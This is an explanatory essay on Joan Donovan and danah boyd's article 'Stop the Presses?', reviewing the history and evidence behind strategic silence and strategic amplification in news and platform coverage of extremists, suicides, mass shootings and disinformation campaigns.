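# "Stop the Presses?": Joan Donovan and danah boyd on strategic silence and strategic amplification

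## What does the paper propose, and where did the idea come from?

*Stop the Presses?*, by Joan Donovan and danah boyd, is an academic article about the power of news organisations and social media companies to decide what reaches a large audience. Donovan and boyd want editors and platform companies to choose deliberately what they amplify and to answer for the choice. Amplifying a message means carrying it to a larger audience than it would otherwise reach, by news coverage, sharing or algorithmic ranking. The article, whose subtitle begins *Moving From Strategic Silence to Strategic Amplification*, appeared in *American Behavioral Scientist*, online in September 2019 and in print in February 2021 (volume 65, number 2, pages 333–350).

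Donovan, a sociologist, led research on media manipulation at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, before moving to Harvard's Shorenstein Center. boyd, who writes her name without capitals, trained as a computer scientist and founded Data & Society. They use "media manipulation" to mean organised efforts to exploit how news and social media work in order to spread a message or gain attention. The account below takes the article's claims from its published abstract, and further detail from boyd's 2018 talk *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism* and published reports of an op-ed she and Donovan wrote the same year.

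### The argument

Donovan and boyd start from the observation that what a newspaper leaves out can matter as much as what it prints, and they treat leaving something out as an editorial act with public consequences. They call doing this well strategic silence, defined as "the use of editorial discretion for the public good". The Media Manipulation Casebook's entry *Strategic silence* has the same definition, with newsroom standards against reporting on suicide as its example. The definition covers more than silence, since it also fits an editor who runs a story on an inside page, or who reports a massacre but leaves out the killer's manifesto.

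Donovan and boyd then review two American histories, of white violence and of suicide. In both, they find that coverage harmed the public when journalists had no strategy for handling it, and that professional and ethical codes made journalism more responsible. Those codes bound gatekeepers, the people or organisations that decide what reaches the public, who at the time were mainly editors. As boyd put it in her talk, a story could hardly break without a journalist's involvement. Platform companies have since taken over much of this gatekeeping. They present news alongside their users' posts and moderate content on an enormous scale, but they lack comparable standards, both inside each company and across the industry.

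Even with codes for platforms, outsiders could still manipulate search engines and recommendation systems. One way is to exploit a data void, a search term for which little reliable material exists. People then struggle to tell which claims are true.

"Stop the Presses?" proposes strategic amplification, in which newsrooms and platforms would develop best practices for producing news and building the algorithms that spread it, and would accept responsibility for following them. Much of the case rests on precedent. Newspapers once learned restraint, so platforms could learn it too. The histories therefore have to show both that coverage did damage and that restraint reduced it.

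### The Klan and the American Nazi Party

The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s was a revival, founded in 1915, of an older white supremacist organisation. In September 1921 the *New York World* began a 21-part exposé of the Klan. The series drew two million readers nationwide and won the paper a Pulitzer Prize, according to *Charles M. Blow on when the media gives a platform to hate*. Felix Harcourt, a historian of the Klan, told WNYC Studios that by some estimates the series also added more than 100,000 readers to the *World*'s circulation. He said the Klan gained hundreds of thousands of members. Some reportedly joined using a membership form they had cut out of the *World*, which had printed it as part of its evidence.

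How many people joined that way is uncertain. *When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am*, in Nieman Reports, cites Harcourt as saying that "thousands" of readers tore out the form, many fewer than the Klan gained in total. The Klan certainly wanted the attention. Harcourt said its organisers staged events for the press, with record-sized burning crosses and a fleet of aeroplanes with electric crosses hung underneath.

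Black newspapers disagreed about how to respond to the Klan. Some argued for giving it no publicity, a policy then called "dignified silence". Others wanted a more active campaign, and the *Pittsburgh Courier* made a point of covering Klan rallies that ended in riots while white dailies described the organisation's popularity. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, was delighted with the exposé. "Their power is ended," Du Bois (1921) wrote in *Ku Klux Klan*, two months after the series began.

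He was badly wrong about that, since the Klan had millions of members within a few years, but the *World*'s series did not necessarily cause that growth. The historian Kneebone (2015) disputes the usual story, arguing that the series aroused opposition to the Klan, gave its other opponents arguments they later used, and pushed the organisation away from vigilantism and towards politics. He also notes that the Klan had just begun recruiting nationally when the series appeared. Some of the growth would presumably have come anyway, though nobody can say how much.

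Harcourt's account also complicates the lesson. The Klan used boycotts and advertising to pressure newspapers, and many white dailies drifted into fairly neutral coverage that presented the Klan as controversial but widely accepted. The Klan later set up its own newspaper syndicate, the *Kourier*. Silence from hostile papers would have stopped none of this. If the press helped to make the Klan respectable, bland stories may have done as much as sensational ones, and that is more a problem of how editors covered the Klan than of whether they did.

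Donovan and boyd have a better case in the American Nazi Party, which George Lincoln Rockwell founded in 1959. Jewish organisations already had a policy for people like him. S. Andhil Fineberg, a rabbi on the staff of the American Jewish Committee, had developed it in the 1940s and promoted it as the "quarantine treatment", according to the American Jewish Archives' *A Finding Aid to the Solomon Andhil Fineberg Papers*. His targets included Rockwell and an earlier agitator, Gerald L. K. Smith.

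Quarantine meant denying "unwarranted publicity" to hate-peddlers, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Committee Program for Combating Bigots Stresses Quarantine*. Fineberg advised community groups against debating bigots, suing them for libel, putting pressure on the media, or protesting once a hall had accepted a bigot's booking. The groups were to brief local opinion leaders privately before a bigot came to town, answer questions from friendly inquirers, and expose respectable people who were secretly helping. Quarantine thus combined withholding publicity with using it selectively, which made it much closer to what Donovan and boyd later proposed than to a blackout.

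Donovan and boyd told Nieman Reports that the American Nazi Party recruited more members where local papers covered its resurgence in the 1960s than where Jewish groups had persuaded them not to. This is the closest thing in the Klan and Nazi histories to a controlled comparison, but it comes without figures, and towns where Jewish organisations could influence the local editor probably differed from others in ways that also affected recruitment. The party was also small, so it depended on other people's newspapers far more than the Klan did. Dalin (1980), in *Jews, Nazis, and Civil Liberties*, puts the whole American Nazi movement at between 1,500 and 2,000 people in 1977.

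Jewish leaders turned against quarantine in the late 1970s, when Frank Collin, a Chicago Nazi, planned to march through Skokie, a suburb where about 7,000 Holocaust survivors lived. In 1963 the national council that coordinated Jewish community relations had concluded that protests only gave Nazis publicity and made them look like martyrs. By 1978 its chairman, Theodore Mann, found that conclusion "curiously outdated". He wanted counter-demonstrations that would give Jews an outlet for their anguish and teach their neighbours what the swastika meant. Collin called off the march days before it was due, and Dalin reports that people generally believed the prospect of 50,000 counter-demonstrators had frightened him away.

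None of this proves that quarantine had failed to limit recruitment. Collin had picked Skokie to provoke a violent reaction and win wide coverage, the tactic Fineberg designed his method to defeat. But quarantine also meant asking the Nazis' targets to keep quiet about the threat, and the episode shows that by 1978 many of them refused. The recruitment comparison leaves out this burden.

### Suicide

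Donovan supplied the research on the Klan. boyd was, by her own account, "more obsessed" with the Werther effect, the rise in suicides that can follow prominent or detailed reporting of a suicide. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips named this effect of newspaper coverage after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero shoots himself.

Guidelines for reporters grew out of such research. In the United States, suicide researchers, health officials and journalists met at a workshop in New Jersey in 1989, and the Centers for Disease Control published recommendations from it in 1994. The participants assumed that newspapers would go on reporting suicides, so their recommendations, the best-known code of restraint in journalism, are mostly about emphasis and detail. They warned against repetitive or sensational coverage, descriptions of the method, simple explanations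 of why the person died, and treatment that made the death look like a means to an end.

boyd had a personal reason to care whether newsrooms followed it. She sat on the board of Crisis Text Line, an American service that counsels people by text message. In June 2018, after her phone had shown a second *New York Times* alert in a week about a celebrity's suicide, she looked to see how many people were waiting for a counsellor, as boyd (2018) describes in *The Messy Fourth Estate*. Her talk that September included a complaint about how the press had covered the deaths of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain.

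Suicide coverage is the stronger of the two precedents, because health researchers had identified a harm that reporters could reduce while still reporting the news. Readers lose almost nothing when a story omits the method. The rule is harder to apply to extremist politics, where the omitted material may be a movement's beliefs, leaders or size, and a voter could have good reason to want to know all of it.

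### From "silence" to "amplification"

The phrase "strategic silence" is older than the article, and nobody seems sure where it began. boyd attributes it to the scholarly literature on how journalists minimise harm. Nieman Reports found it as a long-standing term in crisis public relations, and in 1990s reporters' complaints that the Clinton White House was stonewalling them. Donovan and boyd brought it to wide notice at the start of June 2018 with an op-ed in *The Guardian*, *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*. The op-ed opened with Rockwell's media strategy, and its headline revived Fineberg's quarantine metaphor. MediaWell summarises it as a challenge to newsrooms to practise strategic silence and so avoid amplifying extremist messages.

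According to boyd, people in the news business "consistently reacted with outrage" to what they took as an instruction to be silent, however much she and Donovan stressed the word "strategic". The publisher of a well-known newspaper told her that the Pentagon regularly asked him not to publish things, and that his duty was to make sure the public heard what it needed to hear. He had taken her proposal as a demand for censorship, like the Pentagon's requests.

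boyd's response came on 13 September 2018, in her talk to the Online News Association's conference in Austin, Texas. She agreed with the publisher and then turned his example round. When a newspaper defies the Pentagon, its lawyers and editors check every line, because they know what a mistake would cost. They have decided that a message must reach the public and have thought hard about how to deliver it. That, she told the audience, is strategic amplification, and newsrooms already practise it. She was asking them to take as much care over language that serves extremists as they take over language that might bring a lawsuit.

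boyd also answered the free speech objection. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains Congress and does not oblige an editor to print anyone. A front page has limited room, so somebody always has to choose what goes on it, and choosing what to amplify "is not the same as curtailing someone's ability to speak". She cited Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. In 1932 he held that Utah could restrict tobacco advertising on billboards because passers-by could not easily avoid it. boyd concluded that Brandeis defended a right to speak but not a right to an audience.

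The distinction works well for newspapers, which have never printed everything, but less well for platforms. A platform that ranks a post lower is doing roughly what an editor does with a dull story, whereas one that closes an account also takes away a place to speak.

Silence remained one option among several after the name changed from "strategic silence" to "strategic amplification." In 2019 Donovan was still recommending that newsrooms consider not covering white supremacist events and ideas, and she told Journalist's Resource, for *10 tips for covering white supremacy and far-right extremists*, that reporters should avoid interviewing white supremacists at all. In Austin, boyd suggested that editors could also cover an attack through its victims and bystanders, or report the attacker's hatred of women without naming the online subculture he belonged to. The new name also allowed for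 giving some subjects more coverage, which "silence" did not. boyd wanted this for subjects such as the disaster then building in the Syrian province of Idlib, which reporters were struggling to get onto front pages.

In the article, Donovan and boyd also place the obligation on platform companies, not only on newsrooms. The op-ed had addressed newspaper editors, and the Austin talk was a plea to journalists, although boyd told them that there was "nothing neutral about an algorithmic system" either. Including platforms is a much larger demand than the one that had upset the publisher. An editor decides about one story at a time and can explain the decision to a colleague, while a platform's engineers write ranking rules that apply to every post at once, including posts that nobody at the company will ever read.

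## How does news coverage help manipulators, and what is the evidence?

In her Austin talk, boyd described a routine that media manipulators repeat. They create a spectacle on social media so that journalists will cover it. They attach an unusual phrase to the spectacle so that people who hear the phrase on the news will search for it online and find material the manipulators have prepared. If a platform then bans them, they present the ban as persecution, which brings more coverage and helps radicalise sympathisers.

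The routine wins recruits only if coverage sends people searching, the searches turn up the manipulators' pages, and some of the searchers are persuaded. boyd argued mostly from examples. Researchers have since measured some of these steps but have hardly studied others.

### "Crisis actor"

boyd's main example began in December 2012, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Within days, conspiracy theorists on talk radio were suggesting that the massacre was a hoax. They said that a hidden government wanted an excuse to restrict guns and that the news media were working for the Obama administration. That left the grieving people on television to explain away, and the conspiracy theorists called them "crisis actors".

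boyd doubted that such a phrase could spread by word of mouth, even on social media, without large news organisations to carry it. So after each mass killing of the next six years, people used fake accounts to ask reporters whether the witnesses might really be crisis actors. They also defaced Wikipedia entries and tried to push the phrase into trending lists and search suggestions. Some had a political agenda, while others just wanted to mock the press.

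According to boyd, the manipulators wanted reporters to publish a denial, because a denial puts the phrase in front of a huge audience that has never heard it. They did not need any reporter to believe them. Most of the audience may well accept the denial, but the people most open to a conspiracy theory tend to distrust the news, so they look for themselves. boyd called this a "boomerang effect".

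Searches for the phrase spiked once news organisations began denying it. In the first days after the shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, searchers found blog posts and online conversations that people had staged to mock the press. They could also find a video by Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind the website InfoWars. It opens with the question of whether its makers are calling the victims actors, and the answer is "No. The media is saying that." The video then suggests that someone had coached David Hogg, a student who survived the shooting and became an activist, and claims that CNN fakes its reports. Even a viewer who rejects most of this has encountered several new ideas, which boyd thought was the purpose.

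She gave no figures for the rise in searches. The shooting, the rumours and the denials also came within days of one another, so the example cannot show how many people searched because of a denial.

### The pastor and the bloggers

Terry Jones, a pastor in Gainesville, Florida, whose church had no more than fifty people, reached the front pages through smaller outlets. In 2010 he used social media to threaten to burn the Qur'an. Large news organisations mostly ignored him at first, but bloggers and small news sites covered him. Their stories, which Yahoo! News's algorithms helped spread, pressured the larger outlets into covering him too. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, publicly regretted that such a man could get "the world's attention", and her remark became another story about him.

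The pastor promised not to go ahead, and the coverage faded. In March 2011 he oversaw a burning after all, and according to boyd, every news outlet covered it. At least 12 people, including at least seven United Nations workers, died in the violent protests that followed in Afghanistan.

boyd told the story to show that large outlets still matter, since they take a message well beyond the readers of blogs. It does show that, but it is an awkward case for anyone recommending silence. The large outlets began with roughly the restraint she wanted, and smaller competitors wore it down. Then, when the attention dried up, the pastor did what he had previously only threatened to do. Some attention-seekers who lose their audience will presumably give up, and others will try something worse. One case cannot show which is more common.

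### What searchers find

"Crisis actor" was a data void because few reliable pages used the phrase. The term "data void" comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine and later wrote a report on the subject with boyd. When news breaks, Google and Bing can fill a void with articles from established outlets. boyd thought YouTube was much worse because it had less material on any given phrase, newsrooms had neglected it, and its recommendations led viewers from one video to the next.

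To find out how common data voids are, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million search queries from social media posts that urged people to look something up. They ran the queries through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced one of the warning banners that Google was then placing above some results. Nearly all of these banners were only for searches with no very good matches. The banner for unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of queries in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024 and none of them in September 2024.

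Google had apparently dropped that banner in August 2024, although the average quality of the sites in its results had hardly changed. Even before then, the banner appeared inconsistently. When the team repeated 301 of the queries every few hours in June 2024, about 3% of those that showed a banner no longer showed it at the next search. The banner also never appeared when a search was limited to a single website, however bad the website was.

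The team then trained a model to recognise results pages like those that had received the banner. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the pages, or about 6,000 to 16,000 queries, as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. The proportion is probably lower among ordinary searches, since people had posted these queries to get others to look them up. But a low proportion is not very reassuring, because a manipulator only needs a void around his own phrase.

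### Imitation

Donovan and boyd cite news coverage of suicide as a precedent, where the harm is that people imitate what is reported. Campaigners have applied the same reasoning to mass shootings, but the evidence for imitation is much better for suicide.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) pooled the results of 20 studies. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's suicide, with a margin of error from 8% to 18%. Where reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting on suicide had no detectable effect, though the studies of it typically followed events for only a day. Results varied considerably between studies, and there were signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. Still, the larger rise in deaths by the same method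 is hard to explain without imitation.

The evidence that restraint saves lives is less certain. In *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, stories were about a third more likely to leave out the suicide method. But only three of the studies counted suicides, and their combined 3% fall could easily be due to chance. The largest fall was in Austria, and it was clearest in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

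Scotti Requena and colleagues also describe a "Papageno effect", in which stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis can reduce suicides. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom others talk out of suicide. If stories like these do save lives, an editor who only cut harmful detail would miss part of the benefit. That favours the "amplification" in Donovan and boyd's title over the "silence".

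For mass shootings, campaigners usually cite Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*. They took the dates of 232 American mass killings between 2006 and 2013, 176 of them with guns, and of 188 school shootings. Their model assumes a background rate of attacks, and lets each attack raise the chance of another by an amount that shrinks day by day. They then worked out how large the boost had to be to fit the real dates:

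expected attacks on a given day = background rate + (new attacks per attack × the share of that effect falling on the day, added up over all earlier attacks)

Each mass killing with guns led on average to 0.30 more, and the effect lasted about 13 days. Each school shooting led on average to 0.22 more. Both estimates have wide margins of error, with a range of 0.12 to 0.56 for the gun killings.

Attacks can cluster in time for reasons unrelated to news coverage. Towers and colleagues suspected coverage because the clusters might have been local if word had spread within a community, but they were not. They also found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, which are more frequent and perhaps less sensational. However, as The Trace (2023) points out, they did not measure coverage.

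In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, however, Lankford and Tomek found no evidence of short-term contagion over the same eight years, though they allowed that copycat effects might exist over longer periods. They compared the real clusters of killings with those in 500 sets of random dates, and killings that had received more public attention with those that had received less.

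According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, such results do not directly contradict one another, because some researchers ask whether the overall rate of attacks rises and others ask whether a particular offender copied another. This explains some of the evidence. The Sandy Hook gunman kept a spreadsheet of earlier killers and their body counts, according to Nieman Reports, and he could have been imitating them even if the national rate did not change. But the distinction does not reconcile Towers with Lankford, who both asked whether mass killings cluster. The answer seems to depend on the statistical method, which is a reason to be wary of either result.

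A better test would measure the coverage itself, but shootings cause coverage, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no effect on potential killers. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, avoided this problem by using disasters in countries where many American emigrants live. These disasters push shootings off American television for reasons unrelated to American gunmen. Using data from 2006 to 2017, they estimated that coverage causes further mass shootings. The estimated effect was large, with a rise of one standard deviation in coverage increasing shootings by about 73% of a standard deviation.

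Their design is the best of these for establishing a cause, provided that foreign disasters affect American shootings only through the news. But *When severe violence becomes a script* summarises work by Fox and colleagues, who found that coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Editors have enough reason to be careful about publishing a killer's name and face, though there is much less evidence for this than for care in covering a celebrity's suicide.

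### Attention and searching

The people who spread "crisis actor" wanted the public to look the term up, so attention matters more to them than imitation. The best measurement of how coverage affects attention is in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), which followed 11 stories invented between July 2023 and December 2024 by a Russian-aligned campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. Each story described a luxury that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had supposedly bought, such as a yacht, a Bugatti or a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

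The stories suited the purpose because hardly anyone had previously mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together. For each story, the researchers measured the share of posts on X naming the couple that also contained the giveaway words, from four weeks before the story appeared to four weeks after. On average, the share rose from less than 0.1% to nearly 8% in the first week. In the second week it was only about one percentage point above normal, and the increase soon disappeared.

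People also searched for the stories, whose share of Google search interest in Zelenskyy rose by 5.3 percentage points in the first week and was still up 2.5 points in the second and 0.8 in the third. The researchers used a language model to sort 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy and found that the share implying he was corrupt rose from about 10% to 17% in the week a story appeared, so the stories were not simply replacing other accusations. The share then fell back, and the campaign had to keep inventing purchases to keep people talking about the subject.

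This supports boyd's claim that a distinctive phrase can send people to a search engine, but the campaign spread its stories mainly by paying social media influencers with large followings, not through journalists. The influencers passed the stories to communities that wanted to believe them. The Cartier story also ran on *The Nation* in Nigeria and on news sites elsewhere in Africa, according to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'*. Warren and colleagues did not separate the effect of those articles from that of the influencers, so their figures cannot show what news coverage adds.

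The evidence that news coverage alone helps manipulators comes mostly from single cases. For example, searches for an obscure misogynistic subculture rose twentyfold after the Toronto van attack of 2018. That year boyd told journalists that they, not algorithms, were the manipulators' real target, but the Storm-1516 disinformation campaign largely bypassed journalists.

### Belief

Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, told Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that he thinks the campaign was meant to change what people talked about, not what they believed. His reasoning was that politicians may mistake one for the other. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story on X while arguing against aid to Ukraine.

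Recruitment does depend on belief, however. According to boyd, a denial drives distrustful people to search, and what they find persuades some of them.

Her boomerang resembles what psychologists call a backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe a falsehood more firmly. Research on warnings mostly suggests the opposite. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Martel and Rand as evidence that warning labels can reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. They mention only a different kind of backfire, in which a warning that a source's reputation is unknown may slightly lower trust in accurate sources.

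boyd's claim could survive this, because it concerns a minority. Suppose a denial convinces nineteen readers in twenty and sends the twentieth to a search engine. An experiment that reported average belief would count the denial a success, and so would the manipulator, who only wanted the twentieth. To test the claim, someone would have to follow distrustful readers from the denial to the search page and see what they believed afterwards. boyd's talk cited no such test, so the boomerang remains a plausible guess.

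Storm-1516 did not depend on denials to spread its stories. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the corruption claim outnumbered posts debunking it by more than 27 to 1. Most X users are therefore unlikely to have first heard the story from the denial, which also did little to stop it.

Robertson and colleagues cite 2024 work by Aslett and colleagues as evidence that using a search engine can increase belief in misinformation, which further supports the idea that searching can persuade. If that is right, "look it up" is poor advice wherever reliable pages are missing. Warning banners generally seem to help people judge bad results, so Google's apparent decision to drop one is hard to understand.

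The evidence is thinnest for the claim that coverage helps manipulators by making them look like martyrs. boyd described a provocateur whom Twitter banned in 2016 after a campaign of racist harassment. He said Twitter was punishing him for being conservative, news outlets gave him a lot of airtime, and he publicly thanked Twitter for making him a celebrity. In August 2018, Apple, Facebook, Spotify and YouTube removed Alex Jones's channels. Reporters covered the removals for days, and thousands of people downloaded Jones's app.

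boyd believed that the provocateur had more influence after his ban than before it, although he had also lost a book deal and his place on other major platforms. She conceded that the 2018 removals cost Alex Jones significant revenue, but said that money was not his priority. Neither case comes with a count of the audience before and after. App downloads show who went looking for a banned man, and miss everyone who would otherwise have come across him and now never did. On these two examples nobody can say whether the bans helped or hurt, so martyrdom, like the boomerang, rests on cases. Researchers have measured the rise in suicides after celebrity reports and the rise in searches after a planted story, and in the second of these the news media played only a small part.

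## What does the proposal ask of editors and platforms, and have they taken it up?

In April 2018 a 25-year-old man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto, killing 10 people and injuring 16. boyd told her Austin audience that the attack was "unquestionably newsworthy", but she objected to one word in the coverage.

Reporters looking for a motive found an angry Facebook post that seemed to link the driver to an earlier killer in California. Both men had apparently used online forums where men blame feminists for their loneliness and claim a right to "a woman". Men on these forums call themselves "incels", short for "involuntarily celibate", and journalists quickly took up the word. Online searches for the subculture rose 20-fold in a day, according to Nieman Reports, and stayed above their earlier level.

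boyd thought the word added drama and very little information. A reporter could have described the driver's hatred of women, and the forums that encouraged it, without giving readers a search term that led to recruiters. "You wouldn't give your readers a phone number to join the KKK," she said. Nor did she accept the excuse that other outlets were already using the word.

boyd was right that the story could do without the word, but printing it might help a parent recognise it on a son's screen. The search figures don't show who was searching, and most of those people were presumably curious or alarmed. boyd said that the forums grew after Toronto but gave no numbers. Her advice makes most sense for the first day or two, while a term is still obscure, and an editor who follows it needs a way to tell when the term no longer is.

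### The tipping point

During the French election of 2017, First Draft, an organisation that helped newsrooms deal with misinformation, published corrections of false stories through its CrossCheck project. Its staff began to worry that correcting a rumour known only to a small community would spread it further. First Draft's *10 questions to ask before covering misinformation* therefore asked how journalists could identify a "tipping point", after which addressing a falsehood does more good than harm. After the French vote, First Draft mostly stopped publishing its findings and emailed them to subscribing newsrooms instead. It concentrated on stories that an algorithm predicted people would share widely.

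In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a report for Data & Society, the communications scholar Whitney Phillips made the tipping point the first of three tests of newsworthiness. She wrote the report after interviewing 50 people who knew the news business well, and Donovan commented on drafts. The first test is whether a story has spread beyond the community it started in. The second is whether covering it would do some social good, such as opening a new conversation. The third is whether coverage could hurt someone, or help a reader attack a source or imitate a crime.

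The Toronto attack immediately passed the first test, but the word "incel", which most of the public had never heard, did not. An editor could therefore reach boyd's decision using Phillips's tests, although the second test partly supports explaining the subculture by name.

Phillips was more torn than boyd about leaving things out. The reporters she interviewed listed the dangers of amplification and then immediately the dangers of doing nothing. If they held back a careful story, worse information might take its place, or a less knowledgeable reporter might get there first. Her example was Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that Hillary Clinton ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizza shop. Articles debunking it were what some readers needed, but they also gave manipulators a blueprint for the next hoax.

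By 2021 the test had become a checklist in First Draft's *Vaccine Insights Study Companion*, which told reporters to check whether a falsehood was moving between platforms, whether other outlets had covered it, whether an influencer had shared it, how much engagement it had, and whether it was moving between communities.

The checklist is more useful as a reason to wait than as a reason to publish, because manipulators can fake or buy several of its signs. The Storm-1516 campaign paid influencers to share its stories about Zelenskyy, so it would have met the influencer criterion on the first day. Counting other outlets is even riskier, because one careless newsroom's story could then justify coverage by all the others. As one commenter on a far-right network said, "All it takes is a single article." After the Parkland shooting, users of the message board 4chan planted false claims linking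 the gunman to white supremacist groups. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremism, published the claim, other outlets followed, and it became front-page news.

First Draft's questions, Phillips's tests and boyd's advice on Toronto all came before "Stop the Presses?". The article's influence is easier to see in guidance from the American Press Institute, which trains and advises newsrooms. The guidance quotes Donovan and boyd's claim that today's information landscape "has destabilized the notion" that editors can use silence strategically, and adopts strategic amplification as the alternative.

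Its main example is a 2019 video slowed down to make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. The video had over a million views before *The Washington Post* covered it. The *Post*'s editors decided that silence would achieve little because so many people had already seen the video, and they began the headline with the word "Faked". Readers who saw only the start of the headline in search results would still learn that the video was fake.

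### Killers' names

Restraint has spread furthest in coverage of mass shootings, largely because bereaved families campaigned for it. Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son Alex and 11 other people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. They ask reporters to play down a killer's name and face once he is no longer at large, never to share his manifesto, and to give more attention to the victims. They still want reporters to cover his background and motives.

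American news organisations kept quiet about the kidnapping of their own correspondents, including David Rohde of *The New York Times* and Richard Engel of NBC. When editors said that withholding information was against their principles, Tom Teves reasonably asked why they would do it for their own people and not for his child.

Some journalists agreed with him. Anderson Cooper of CNN made a policy of not naming mass shooters. At NPR, the American public radio network, the standards editor Mark Memmott wrote in an internal memo that "the name of the shooter does NOT have to be endlessly repeated". He praised a segment that explained how the Las Vegas gunman had modified his rifles. The segment never used the man's name and was no worse for leaving it out.

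The best numbers come from coverage of the March 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a white supremacist killed 51 people. For Columbia Journalism Review's *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting*, Donovan and four colleagues examined 6,337 stories from 508 news sources in five English-speaking countries. They checked them against seven guidelines drawn from No Notoriety and similar campaigns. Only 14% of US publications named the gunman, compared with 30% of British ones. A week after the attack, none of the sources linked directly to his manifesto, though the *Daily Mail* had briefly let readers download it.

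These percentages understate how often readers saw his name. Fewer than 20% of all the stories named him, but nearly half of those shared most on Facebook did. His livestream of the attack reached about 4,000 people before Facebook removed it, but more than a million may have watched footage on three British newspaper websites. That second estimate comes from the campaign group Hacked Off, reported in Novara Media's *British Tabloids Amplified Terrorist Propaganda Following Christchurch Attack, Analysis Finds* (2019). A few popular outlets can therefore undo much of what others achieve by withholding names and footage.

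Outlets could find readers without naming the killer. The week's most popular story, with almost 1.4 million Facebook shares, was the *New Zealand Herald*'s set of biographies of the victims.

Donovan and her colleagues concluded that more journalists were asking how to prevent such tragedies. But they had no comparable count from an earlier massacre, so their figures cannot show a trend.

New Zealand's editors went further in preparing for the gunman's trial. Five large news companies agreed in the NZ Media Freedom Committee's *Reporting the Trial of Brenton Tarrant* (2019) to limit coverage of statements championing white supremacy, including his manifesto, as far as open justice allowed. They would not report any messages, symbols or hand signals that he or his associates used to promote white supremacist ideology, and would blur any such signals they could not keep out of pictures. The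 agreement did not require them to withhold his name. He pleaded guilty in March 2020, so the editors never had to apply the agreement to a full trial.

Donovan and boyd's article came out six months after the attack, so it cannot have influenced the coverage. Donovan may have influenced it personally, since she was among the experts who advised journalists not to quote the manifesto. In October 2026, after attacks in schools, media experts interviewed for Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Tragedia to nie wyścig o kliki. Jak relacjonować ataki w szkołach* were still advising Polish reporters not to make attackers recognisable.

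### Politicians' falsehoods

News outlets showed much less restraint with political falsehoods. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the press, found that when outlets' Twitter accounts repeated a false claim by President Trump, they failed to rebut it 65% of the time, which came to 19 unrebutted falsehoods a day. One exception came before the 2018 midterm elections, when MSNBC declined to broadcast a Trump speech about a caravan of migrants and said it would check his remarks before reporting the important parts.

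A president is harder to play down than a gunman, because voters need to know what he believes and may do. Kyle Clark, a Denver television anchor who had cut back on naming killers, thought journalists had a duty to report a public figure's words "no matter how outrageous". Trump could also reach millions on Twitter without journalists. The American Press Institute concluded that the press often no longer decides what the public hears from a president, and can only annotate what people have already heard.

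That is a good reason to report many of Trump's falsehoods, but not to repeat them without correction. A headline that only attributes a false claim to him, with "Trump says", can mislead readers even if it reports his words accurately.

### Objections from newsrooms

Erik Wemple, media critic of *The Washington Post*, told Nieman Reports that withholding a national figure's false tweet, or information about a gunman, "starts to run into the public's right to know". boyd replied that the issue is when reporting on a conspiracy turns into "aiding and abetting" it. Phillips said that reporters could keep the story and focus on the people affected. Neither said exactly where an editor should stop. Wemple also objected to sheriffs and police chiefs telling newsrooms what to print, and wanted editors to decide for themselves. Donovan and boyd leave the decision with editors too, so the disagreement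 is narrower than it sounds.

The film-maker Errol Morris asked who would have the authority to decide. He had failed to find an American distributor for *American Dharma*, his 2018 documentary about Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. At a newspaper, the editor decides, and readers who disagree can buy another paper. It is much harder to say who should decide for a platform that billions of people use.

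Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* worried that rumours would fill the gap if the press withheld a killer's name. When a student killed nine people at Umpqua Community College in Oregon in 2015, right-wing websites called him a Muslim, an Islamist or an ISIS sympathiser, though he had described himself as a non-religious Republican. Clark avoids most of this problem by naming a suspect on the first day, when the public may have useful information, and then gradually using the name less. Follman favoured a similar approach, which he called "strategic diminishment".

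The most serious objection to strategic silence is that investigating killers has exposed official failures. The gunman who killed about two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017 had a domestic violence conviction from his time in the Air Force, which should have prevented him from buying a gun. Journalists discovered that the Air Force had never sent the conviction to the FBI's database. In Parkland, the authorities had missed or ignored signs that the gunman was dangerous. When reporters at the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel* began leaving his name out, their managing editor, Dana Banker, made them put it back "within reason".

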